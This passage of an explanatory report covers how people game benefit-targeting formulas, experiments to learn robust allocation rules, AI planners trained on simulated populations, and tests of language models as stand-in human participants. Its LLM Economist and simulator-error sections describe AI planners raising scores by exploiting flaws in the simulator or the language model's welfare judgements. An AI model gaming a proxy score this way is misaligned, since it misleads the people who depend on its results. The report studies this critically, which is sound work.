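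The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially. This made sense for a test of the method, but it means the average benefit for a randomly chosen prediction task could be smaller. Their model also overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

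An agency should be careful about applying these numbers to welfare. The experiment measured how people changed their phone use for a few dollars a week, not what they would say or do to get a home or a monthly benefit. The phone data explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even the best rule was a poor guide to whom to pay. Participants did not compete for a fixed budget, and they could send extra texts without lying to an official. The method of measuring the response first and then choosing the weights still applies.

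### Whether simpler methods would have done as well

Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate dropping the half of the features that were easier to manipulate. For income, this would have cut the predicted error of a disclosed rule from $3.88 to $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule. For intelligence, it would have raised the error slightly, from $4.988 to $4.991, compared with $4.975 for the robust rule.

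These differences are so small that many agencies might reasonably prefer to drop the features that are easy to change, which is much easier to explain. They would still need to know which features those are. In Kenya, for instance, average battery level was easy to change and was also among the most useful predictors.

In simulations, retraining performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining. An agency that revises its formula once a year would need about four years to reach the best point, and would then have to know to stop retraining.

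### Why the best rule may be a lottery

Under the Kenyan rules, a person's recorded behaviour fully determined their payment. In *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, Munro (2020) lets the planner give help with some probability instead, and shows that a rule that leaves nothing to chance is not always best.

Munro's example is a shop that can offer a half-price coupon to customers who leave an item in their online basket. Half of the customers are keen and would buy anyway, which earns the shop $10 without a coupon and $5 with one. The other half are reluctant and buy only if they get a coupon, and then only 75 percent of the time, so a coupon given to one of them earns $3.75 on average. Reluctant customers always leave the item in the basket. Keen customers normally buy at once, but will wait if the coupon is worth more to them than the trouble of waiting. The value they place on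 that trouble is spread evenly between $0 and $10.

If everyone who waits gets a $5 coupon, half of the keen customers wait, and the shop earns $5.625 per customer. If each person who waits has a 75 percent chance of a coupon, waiting is worth only $3.75 to a keen customer, so 37.5 percent of them wait, and the shop earns $5.703 per customer. It loses some sales to reluctant customers but gives fewer unnecessary discounts.

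An ordinary experiment would miss this. Even when half of the keen customers are waiting, a coupon raises the average profit from people who wait by $0.83, so comparing those with and without coupons would favor giving one to everybody. Munro's general condition also includes the effect of people drawn in by a better chance of a coupon. Suppose everyone who waits gets a coupon, and the shop considers lowering the chance to 99 percent. It would lose about 0.6 cents per customer from those already waiting but save about 1.25 cents because fewer keen customers would wait. The two effects balance at a 75 percent chance.

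A rule with no randomness remains best when the people who change their behaviour are those the planner wants to reach. Munro gives the example of a firm that offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a training course. Only advanced customers value the upgrade, so the offer attracts more of the customers who benefit from it, and the firm should make it to everyone who completes the course. For an aid agency, some randomness may help if a benefit mainly leads better-off households to hide assets, but it would only turn some poor families away if the benefit mainly leads them to gather their documents and apply.

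The coupon lottery raises profit by just 1.4 percent, and it leaves customers worse off on average. It deters people only if they know about it. Keen customers who act as if a coupon were certain, as many people might when a programme's rules are hard to follow, will wait just as often, and the lottery will achieve nothing. Munro assumes that the planner has no fixed budget. When the number of homes is fixed, as in the earlier example based on Liu and colleagues' work, a lottery also lowers the total need served. Whether it is fair to refuse some needy people by lot to discourage others is a separate question.

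### Learning the rule by experiment

Björkegren and colleagues can predict the response to a formula that nobody has tried, but only by assuming how people weigh costs and benefits. Munro's sequential experiment avoids that assumption by trying rules and measuring the results.

In each period, the planner announces a rule that gives every recorded type of person a probability of receiving help. People respond, the planner allocates the help, and staff measure the average outcome. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, then fits a smooth curve to the results so far and estimates its uncertainty for each untried rule. The planner next tries the rule whose predicted outcome plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. This leads it to explore promising rules and gradually concentrate on the best ones. The method requires only that small changes to the rule produce small changes in the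 average outcome.

Munro tested the experiment in a simulation based on a survey of online workers. In one wave, the workers could answer an optional algebra question for no extra pay, and 41 percent got it right. In another, a right answer earned $1, ten times the basic fee, and 60 percent got it right. People who disliked maths improved slightly more than people who liked it, so the bonus made the answer a worse guide to who liked maths. Munro then simulated a planner designed to reward only people who liked maths, over 500 periods with 2,000 people in each. The best rule gave the bonus to 66 percent of those who answered correctly, and the experiment quickly came close to that rule.

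A shop can change its coupons every week, but a welfare agency could not run anything like 500 periods. Munro suggests that a planner could try several rules at once in separate groups, provided people learn about the rule only from others in their own group. Different towns might serve as the groups, although people move and talk between towns. The number of periods needed also grows quickly with the number of recorded types, because the planner must learn a separate probability for each type.

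An earlier version of the paper, Munro (2021), *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, describes a method that gives each person a slightly different version of the rule within the same period, then moves the rule in whichever direction worked better. It includes a small online experiment that somewhat resembled a proxy means test. The planner predicted people's income from their self-reported age, education and car ownership, and paid a bonus that rose with the prediction. The rule learned by experiment put less weight on the answers that people were more likely to falsify, and predicted income better than a rule fitted in the usual way.

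In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) account for a fixed number of places, which Munro leaves out. Their main example is a college that scores applicants with fixed weights and sets each year's cut-off to fill its places. Students know last year's cut-off and decide how hard to work. After a low cut-off, many students might think a place is within reach and work for it, which would push the cut-off up and could discourage others the following year. The cut-off may swing like this for some time, but Sahoo and Wager give conditions under which it settles at a single level. They argue that a planner should judge its weights by the results at that level.

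To find better weights, the planner makes small random changes to the weights and the cut-off for each applicant. The changes average out to zero, so they barely affect the overall cut-off. A regression of the outcomes on these changes then shows which way to adjust the weights. Sahoo and Wager tested this only in simulations, one of them built on records of American students from 1988. In a real benefit programme, two neighbours with identical answers could get different decisions. Each applicant would also need to know their own version of the rule for the experiment to work.

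### When the estimates are wrong

A committed rule can do worse than retraining if the planner wrongly estimates how far people will shift their scores. In the worked example, half of the people shift by 2β. A planner that estimates a shift of only β will choose a weight of 0.77 and have an error of 0.406. One that estimates 4β will choose 0.42 and have an error of 0.370. Both do worse than retraining, which has an error of 0.318 and doesn't need an estimate of the shift.

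The Kenyan results are more encouraging on this point. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, a rule based on them would have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence. The researchers suggest that rough estimates may be enough if they keep the planner away from the features that are easiest to game. An agency could ask its own caseworkers for such estimates, since they probably know which answers people change.

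A more serious problem arises when people's ability to change their behaviour is linked to their need. The 2026 appendix simulates this link in both directions. When the people who ought to get more found it easier to change their behaviour, their response was informative, and the standard rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5. A rule that accounted for the link cut the error to 10.4. When these people found it harder to change, the standard rule's error rose to 80.1, and the rule that accounted for the link reduced it only to 29.5. Ordinary regression produced the same weights in both cases because the link did not appear in data from before people responded.

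Housing and welfare programmes may often be in the worse of these situations, because applicants who are very ill or have no adviser will find it harder to learn which survey answers are rewarded. A planner can estimate the link only for traits it observes when it measures costs. In Kenya, the model let costs vary with self-reported technical skill and treated the remaining variation in costs as unrelated to people's natural behaviour.

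The cost model also assumes that each person acts alone. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them. The researchers could not estimate most such links between behaviours precisely, so their final model left them out. One of the online workers suggested that two friends could call each other and leave the line open all day. Officials can coordinate on a far larger scale. The municipality in Colombia that recorded identical answers for 45,000 people did so without the effort of 45,000 separate manipulations, so an experiment that rewarded individual households would have greatly underestimated how much manipulation was possible there. A coordinated group could also mislead a sequential experiment by behaving well until the planner settled on a rule that suited the group.

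People's ability to shift their behaviour also changes as they learn. Each reward in Kenya lasted a week, long enough to send more texts but not to find an adviser or share tips with coworkers. In the worked example, if the people who can shift learn to shift twice as far, the committed rule's error will rise from 0.289 to 0.652. An agency that commits to a rule therefore still has to remeasure the response from time to time. Before it changes the weights, it should estimate how people would respond to the new ones, because the weights that best fit the latest records will usually be too high.

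## Testing policies on simulated populations

If an agency had a simulated population, it could try each rule there and estimate how people would respond without changing anyone's benefits. It could run hundreds of experiments in the time it now takes to revise a formula once.

Most of these systems have an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the policy stays fixed while simulated people try different behaviour and keep whatever serves them best. In the outer loop, the planner looks at the results, changes the policy and starts the inner loop again. As with a committed rule, the planner moves first and people respond. The inner loop has to run until people finish adapting. Otherwise the planner would judge a tax rise by the revenue it brings in before anyone has cut their hours.

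### Simulated taxpayers

The best-known early example is the AI Economist, published in 2022, which designed income taxes for a small simulated economy. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the workers in this economy as gathering wood and stone, building houses for income and trading materials with one another. They differ in building skill, which the planner cannot see. Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program learns to repeat actions that earned it more reward. The workers' reward rises with income and falls with effort, while the planner tries to balance output against equality.

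*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI Economist's simulated world is so far from a real economy that policies learned in it transfer poorly. The EconGym platform includes banks, firms, pension authorities and households that age, and it can simulate 10,000 people, compared with 10 in the AI Economist. This lets a planner study many more questions, such as how pensions and taxes interact, but it also adds behaviour that the simulator can get wrong.

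*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers with a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 workers has an earning power drawn from 2023 US income data and a written character, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. At every step, each worker chooses how many hours to work. The same language model plays the planner, which adjusts the seven US federal income tax rates once per "tax year" and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares.

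With tax years of 8 steps, the planner reached 62 percent of the highest social welfare the researchers had found. With 128 steps it reached 90 percent, and 256 steps brought no further gain. The planner made a similar number of revisions in the 8-step and 128-step runs, about 39 and 47, but workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. The 8-step years therefore probably did worse because the planner evaluated each change while workers were still adjusting.

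Karten and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with actual US rates and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets the tax rate on an extra dollar earned at a given income to (1 − G)/(1 − G + ae). G is the value that society puts on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to the average person, and a describes how incomes are spread around and above that point. The last term, e, is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. If G is 0.25, a is 1.5 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 50 percent. If e doubles to 1, the best rate falls to 33 percent. However, e may change when the tax changes.

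The planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93 percent over US rates, and the Saez taxes raised it by 114 percent. The paper's abstract says that the planner improved on Saez, but Saez did better both in this test and in a simpler one with three tax brackets. The two schedules are also not independent. Because no single value of e fits seven brackets, the researchers made small changes to the planner's own tax schedule and called the best version Saez. Its higher score is better read as a sign that the planner stopped searching too early.

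The 93 percent gain is in a welfare score that depends partly on the language model's assessment of the taxes. A simulated worker loses utility if its character would be dissatisfied with them, and one wrongly set bracket is enough to halve that utility. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied because it kept at least 65 cents of its next dollar and paid less than 25 percent overall, though neither limit appears in its character description. A planner can therefore raise the welfare score by finding tax rates that satisfy these characters. Karten and colleagues did not compare the simulated results with the behaviour of real taxpayers.

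### Learning the response from records

Zhang and colleagues let the planner learn how a population behaves instead of having someone specify it by hand. Their Social World Model assumes that people have lasting traits that the planner cannot observe, such as skills and preferences. One neural network infers these traits from a complete history of what people did. Another predicts from them what the population will do next under a given policy. The planner then trains on these predictions, which takes far fewer resources than training on the population itself. Since the planner never has a complete history of people it is still dealing with, a third network learns to estimate their traits from what they have done so far.

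The method needed less experience than competing methods to choose sites for five facilities used by eight people, and to arrange four people into teams. It also set taxes for four workers in the AI Economist's simulated world. Its taxes led to as much economic output as those of a planner with no model of the population, and to more equality. A planner whose model ignored hidden traits also raised equality, but greatly reduced output.

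In all three tests, however, the model learned about a simulated population. A real agency would have only records from the few formulas it has used, and these contain little about how people would react to a very different one.

### When people met the AI's policy

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have gone further and tested a planner's policy on people. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an online investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four get 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 percent before a rule divides it among the players.

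Suppose the three poorer players get 2 coins each. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and an equal split gives each player 6.4. The poorer players have more than tripled their money, but the richer one has lost 3.6 coins and would do better to keep all 10. If the richer player keeps them, the fund grows to only 9.6 coins, and an equal split gives each of the four players 2.4. A good rule has to help the poorer players without making the richer one stop contributing.

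The researchers first recorded people playing a game under several rules and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. New groups of people played under the planner's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final paid game. The main test had 2,508 participants.

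| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By number of coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Where inequality was greatest, it only tied statistically with the liberal egalitarian rule, getting 47.4 percent of the vote. When all players started equal, it overpaid those who gave more. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) suggests that this helped players learn faster that contributing earned them more, since nobody had told them the rule.

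A second planner had the same training except that its simulated players tried to maximise their own winnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, it learned to neglect the richer player and pay mainly the other three, who could outvote that player. But when 736 new participants tried both rules, the richer players soon stopped contributing under this one, which hurt everyone, including the majority it favoured. Overall, 57.2 percent preferred the rule from the planner trained on imitations of people. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules performed almost identically, so the assumption of self-interest did harm only when endowments were unequal.

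### A shared pool that can run dry

The shared fund in that game started afresh each round. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a pool that could run out. The planner hands out some of a pool of 200 units to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 percent, so the pool shrinks unless players return at least 71 percent of what they received. This game is closer to rationing than the earlier one, because each allocation affects how much is available in the next round.

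The experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four policies, and lasted up to 40 rounds. Equal shares encouraged people to keep everything, and only 5 percent of those games finished with all four players still playing. The opposite policy gave people shares in proportion to what they had last returned, so someone who got little could return little and then got even less. At least one player lasted to the end in 60 percent of those games, but no game kept all four. A mixture of the two policies kept all four players to the end in 30 percent of games.

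The planner was trained on neural networks that imitated an earlier group of players. With real people, it produced about 150 percent more surplus than the proportional policy, the best of the others. The surplus was also shared more equally. Its Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete equality, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. At least one player lasted to the end in 65 percent of games, and in more than half of those all four did. The planner was more generous when the pool was full. It often cut off players who returned too little, but let them back in after a short time.

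The simulation had closely predicted the total surplus, how equally people shared it and how long the pool lasted. But this was a fairly easy test, because the imitated players and the new ones played the same game, with one kind of decision and small stakes, and the researchers had data from several hundred games. A welfare agency has no such data for a formula it has never used, and its applicants can respond in ways the game did not allow, such as finding an adviser or leaving a job.

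### Whether language models respond as people do

Language models offer a way around this shortage of data, because they have already read a great deal about how people behave. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested this by rerunning 12 classic studies with language models as the participants. They used ten models:

- Mistral Nemo, from July 2024
- GPT-5 Nano, GPT OSS 20b and GPT OSS 120b, from August 2025
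- Qwen3 Next 80b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, from the last four months of 2025
- Gemma 4 26b, from 2026

One score measured whether simulated and human participants led to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 0.53 out of 1. Another score measured whether effects were the right size. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring 0.265, whereas Liu and colleagues estimate that repeating the studies on people would give about 0.93. The average effect size was sometimes about right, but the models did not reproduce which effects were larger than others. This matters a great deal for a planner, which has to choose between rules by comparing their effects.

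The models did worst on strategic games, the part of the test most like responding to an allocation rule. Remembering the studies didn't help much. In one game about trust, DeepSeek V3.2 identified the original study in 95 percent of runs but scored only 0.29 at reproducing its results. Giving simulated participants an age, gender and education improved agreement for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story didn't improve it further on average.

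Larger models were no better than smaller ones, but most of the ten are small or cheap versions of their makers' models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight newer models, all from 2026, on 30 tasks from classic social experiments. Each task changes one thing, such as whether players can punish those who contribute nothing. In one test, a model reads about the experiment and predicts which way the change will push the outcome. In the other, copies of the model act as the participants, each seeing only what a participant would see, and a program works out the result. The score is the share of runs with the effect in the right direction minus the share with it reversed.

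| Model | Predicting the effect | Reproducing it | Runs with the effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 29% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 35% |

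Every model was much better at predicting an effect than at reproducing it. In one task, people are expected to give a comment more upvotes if it starts with an upvote. The models usually predicted this, but in the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, so the starting score had no effect. In another task, simulated users of a shared resource took about 68 of its 80 units in the first round, whether or not others could see who had taken what.

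Zheng and colleagues think that small errors build up as simulated people react to one another. Suppose one person chooses left or right at random, and a second person sees that choice before making their own. Suppose also that real people always copy the first choice, while simulated people always do the opposite. Each person would still choose left half the time in both cases, so a check on individual choices would miss the error. Consistent with this account, the models did worse on tasks with more steps between the change and the outcome. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers assigned the number of steps by hand and the tasks also differed in other ways.

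Tasks about networks and communication had the lowest average score for reproducing effects, at 0.011, which means that nearly as many runs produced effects in the wrong direction as in the right one. The response in Uruguay seems to have spread through this kind of contact, so a simulated workforce built from these models could easily have failed to reproduce it.

The eight models do not include the most capable ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by then, and a stronger model might do better. But the evidence so far does not show that general ability is enough, since even GLM-5.3 reversed a fifth of the effects. An agency that wants to use a newer model should test it on tasks close to its own programme rather than rely on its reputation or its predecessors' failures.

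### How a planner finds a simulator's mistakes

Using a poor simulator to study one policy gives one wrong answer, but using it to search through many makes a planner more likely to pick policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose a planner tries 100 policies whose true benefits vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulator's errors are random and vary just as much. If both follow a bell curve, the policy that scores best will look about 3.5 points better than average but will really be 1.8 points better. If the errors are three times as large, it will look 7.9 points better but will really be 0.8 points better. Searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 would then raise the apparent gain to 12.2 points but the real gain to only 1.2.

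Systematic errors are worse, because the search selects policies that benefit from them. If simulated workers never leave formal jobs to protect a benefit, the simulation will show no drawback to a strict income limit with monthly checks, and the planner may well recommend one. The clearest case among these experiments is the policy that neglected the richer player in Koster and colleagues' 2022 game. The planner found a good policy for the players it was given, but the policy failed because people with more to lose behaved differently from those players.

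Better planners make this problem more serious. In the LLM Economist, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, raised welfare from 90 to 98 percent of the attainable level. That is an improvement only if the simulated welfare is worth having. If the simulator had mistakes, the stronger model would also be better at finding policies that score well because of them.

The most convincing remedy so far is to keep collecting data from people. In both of Koster and colleagues' projects, researchers added data from new human players to the training of later versions. This corrects the simulator under the policies that the planner has come to favour, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues' method also repeatedly updates its model with new records, but an agency could get those only by deploying another policy.

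A simpler policy may help too. Koster and colleagues studied what their 2025 planner did and wrote a short rule that imitated it. The rule sustained the pool as well as the planner did and was more popular with players. A short rule is also less able to fit a simulator's quirks, and staff can ask whether real people would react to each part of it as the simulation assumes.

Attempts to make simulated people more accurate have had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues drew each answer at random from one of ten models, the answers agreed less with human results than those of a typical single model. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 background material about the experiments, which did not help. They then gave it its own prediction of the effect, which raised its score from 0.453 to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance. Minor rewording of the instructions changed the score more, with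 results ranging from 0.220 to 0.593. This range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models.

Zheng and colleagues got a more promising result in one check, when they asked GLM-5.3 to write explicit rules for the participants' behaviour instead of playing the participants itself. A simulation that followed those rules scored 0.853. GLM-5.3 had information about how the simulated environment worked when it wrote the rules, which an agency's model would not have for a real town. But a caseworker can also read written rules and point out what is missing.

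### From simulation to a pilot

The standard of evidence should depend on what the agency wants from the simulation. If simulated applicants find a loophole, such as qualifying by splitting one household into two, staff can check whether it exists by reading the regulations, even if the simulated people are unrealistic. A claim that one rule will leave fewer people hungry than another needs much more support because it depends on how real people behave.

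The most useful test would be whether the simulator reproduces responses that have already happened. A simulated Colombia should show scores bunching below 47 only after officials learn the formula. The simulator should also predict a large response among Uruguayan coworkers and a small, brief one to the Indonesian question about televisions. It would fail if it predicted a large response everywhere, or if it got the direction of each response right but ranked them wrongly by size. These cases may be in a language model's training data, so an agency should also test the simulator on changes in its own past that nobody has written about.

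The proposed rule should keep its advantage when staff reword the simulation's instructions, change the language model and assume that people will respond more strongly than expected. If the rule does better than the alternatives under one wording and worse under another, the agency cannot use the simulation as a reason to prefer it. Adopting a rule that differs only slightly from one already in use also requires less trust in the simulator than adopting a radical one.

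Before any real benefits are at stake, the agency could pay people similar to its applicants to take part in an experiment like Koster and colleagues'. Staff should first write down the simulator's predictions, including how much each group would gain or lose, and then compare them with what people do. The experiment has to include the inequalities that the programme will face, because Koster and colleagues' self-interested simulated players would have passed this test when all players had equal wealth but failed it when one was richer.

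If the predictions hold up, a small, reversible pilot would be reasonable. It should mainly measure how people respond, because a paid game cannot show what they do over months with their rent at stake. The agency should also decide in advance which results would end the pilot, such as a sudden cluster of scores at the threshold or a fall in applications from the people in greatest need.

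## Whether targeting by prediction helps, and how to tell

Records from a pilot program can mislead an agency even when nobody games the system, because acting on a prediction can prevent or cause the predicted outcome. Suppose a school's model flags 100 students and predicts that 40 of them will drop out. Any of these situations could follow.

| | Dropouts without flags | Dropouts with flags | Effect of the flags |
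|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, useful help | 40 | 20 | 20 fewer |
| Pessimistic model, useless help | 20 | 20 | None |
| Accurate model, useless help | 40 | 40 | None |
| Pessimistic model, harmful label | 20 | 40 | 20 more |

The school only sees what happens when students are flagged. If the model predicted 40 dropouts and the school counts 20, the prediction looks too high, but the help may have prevented the other 20. If the school counts 40, the prediction looks right, but the flags may have done nothing or may have caused half of the dropouts. An evaluator who judged the model by its accuracy would prefer the result with 40 dropouts.

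If staff see the flags for only a random half of the students, the other half form a comparison group that shows what happens without the flags, as in the Swiss experiment with employment caseworkers. An agency that won't randomise can compare people just either side of a cut-off, as in the study of coworkers in Uruguay. This gives little information about people far from the cut-off, who may be the ones in most need.

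### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11 percent of students high-risk and 6 percent moderate-risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk students did, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk and under 70 percent of the high-risk students.

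The scores therefore ranked students well, but they were far too low. Of the white students given about a 35 percent chance of graduating, 80 percent graduated. Non-white students who graduated at the same rate had predictions of about 60 percent, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached white students before non-white students at equal risk.

Successful help would also make predictions look too pessimistic, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, because the threshold comparison found a much smaller effect. Moving a student from the moderate to the high-risk label seems to have raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of -2 to 11.6 points. Moving from low to moderate risk seems to have added 2.2 points, and that interval also includes zero.

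The estimate for the high-risk label is based on 1,888 students. If the state had randomly assigned the two labels to those students, and about 83 percent had graduated, the margin of error would have been roughly 3.5 percentage points instead of 6.8, small enough to distinguish an effect of 4.8 points from chance. The threshold comparison is less precise because the analyst has to estimate the trend on each side of the cut-off as well as the jump between them.

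Even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret, because the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students got (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). A small effect could mean that the help was weak or that students never got it. The label may also have done some harm. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably seen her as high risk, told The Markup that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). That is one person's opinion, but the threshold comparison would measure the combined effect of any such discouragement and any help.

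Rationing can also make a label look useful when it only changes who gets help. Imagine two similar students, each with an 80 percent chance of graduating, and one counselling place that adds 5 points. If the place goes to the student labelled high-risk, that student's chance rises to 85 percent and the other's stays at 80, so comparing them shows a gain of 5 points. Without labels, the counsellor would be equally likely to pick either student, so each would have an 82.5 percent chance. The expected number of graduates is the same with or without the label.

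Randomising whole schools avoids this, because it compares totals. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Even an accurate prediction can add little to what teachers know. According to Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, the researchers in the two-year trial thought one reason for its results was that the comparison schools were already doing much the same thing without the system.

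### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They then took the 11 percent of students in a test set of about 40,000 whom each model rated most at risk. In the group picked by the full model, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent in the group picked by the school-level model.

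If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for every student who is not already almost sure to graduate, then helping either group of 4,400 students produces 220 additional graduates. The full model finds students at higher risk, but helping them produces no more graduates than helping the other group.

The argument assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same amount. If help instead prevents one dropout in five, it produces about 340 more graduates in the group with a 39 percent dropout rate and about 280 more in the group with a 32 percent rate, and the individual scores are worth having. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the groups of students they checked, but their intervals were so wide that they could easily have missed a difference.

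School-level targeting works in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts. Targeting schools also lets the state fund measures that can't be targeted using individual scores, such as smaller classes. The main drawback is that it can miss struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of the students in the test set had an individual prediction below 90 percent but were outside the school-level model's high-risk group. The researchers reply that staff in those schools have more time for these students, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

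### Need and benefit

A planner that ranks people by risk relies on the assumption that those most in need will gain at least as much from help as anyone else. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using data on 4,749 households eligible for a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya. Because the charity had randomized who got the money and when, the researchers could use the kind of facts found in a proxy means test to predict how much each household would consume without the transfer and how much the transfer would add.

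The researchers predicted which half of households would be most deprived and which half would gain most from the transfer. The first group consumed 45 percent less per person than the second, but the transfer raised consumption by 64 percent more in the second group. Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and gains. Larger households were less deprived without the money and also gained more from it.

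The researchers then worked out which households a planner should choose if it values a given gain more when the household is poorer. Across a conventional range of preferences, including fairly strong ones for redistribution, the planner chose at least as many households with the largest gains as it did most-deprived households.

This does not mean that aid agencies should pass over the destitute. The comparison was among poor people, since all the households had already met the charity's own poverty criteria. The researchers also point out that an agency might give cash to those who can use it best while running other programmes to remove whatever holds the poorest back.

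Predicting benefit is also harder than predicting need. It requires records of similar people with and without the help, which a strict cut-off rarely produces. Accuracy also depends on the method. The households picked by an ordinary regression on the Kenyan data gained far less than it had predicted. People could also game a benefit formula. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year tended to gain more from the transfer, but if the formula rewarded loan applications, people would have a reason to make them.

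China's Dibao programme, which pays cash to households below a local income line, gives some evidence of whether officials favour poorer households or those predicted to gain more. Local staff visit applicants and talk to their neighbours, and county officials decide. In *Who Is Prioritized?*, Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) studied 3,102 households that were not receiving the benefit in 2017, 265 of which were receiving it in 2019. They fitted a score to best explain which households got the benefit, using seven household characteristics and the predicted gains in food consumption and education spending. The score lost about 34 percent of its explanatory power when they stopped it from favouring poorer households, but only about 4 percent when they removed both predicted gains and refitted it.

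The result on income is convincing, though expected because the law makes income a condition. The result on gains is much weaker. The researchers calculated the predicted gains from the same seven characteristics already in the score, so the score could largely make up for losing the predicted gains. In a separate check on counties left out of the fitting, a similar set of predictions did worse than assuming that every household gains the same amount. Officials may have ignored benefit or judged it in ways that these predictions did not capture.

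### When area averages are enough

Shirali and colleagues turned the lesson from Wisconsin into a general model. A planner has a fixed budget and a population divided into areas, such as schools or neighbourhoods. Help adds a fixed amount to a person's welfare, up to a maximum, so people who are well off gain less. The planner can either pay for individual predictions and help the people with the lowest predicted welfare, or skip the predictions and help people in the areas with the fewest well-off residents.

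Individual targeting loses part of the budget to prediction, while area targeting loses part of it to well-off people in poor areas. In the simplest version, everyone in a chosen area gets help, and the share of well-off people rises evenly from r(1 − g) in the poorest area to r(1 + g) in the richest, where r is the average share and g measures inequality between areas. If the budget can reach a fraction b of the population, the share of well-off people in the chosen areas is r(1 − g(1 − b)). If prediction costs at least that share of the budget, area targeting is sure to do at least as well as individual targeting, even if the predictions are perfect.

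With r at 30 percent, prediction has to cost less than the following shares of the budget to have any chance of winning.

| Well-off share, poorest to richest area | Budget reaches 10% of people | Budget reaches 50% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 54% | 8.4% | 18% |
| 24% to 36% | 24.6% | 27% |

Targeting by prediction is hardest to justify where areas are very unequal and the budget is small. A model with a fixed price also takes up a larger share of a small budget. Local knowledge weakens the case further. If staff in each chosen area can leave out the best-off 30 percent, no help is wasted in areas where the well-off share is 30 percent or less. As long as the budget does not extend beyond those areas, paying for any prediction is a loss.

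The researchers illustrated this with family incomes in groups of American school districts, assuming that prediction takes 20 percent of the budget. Area targeting did better around Los Angeles and in New York State, and individual targeting did better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

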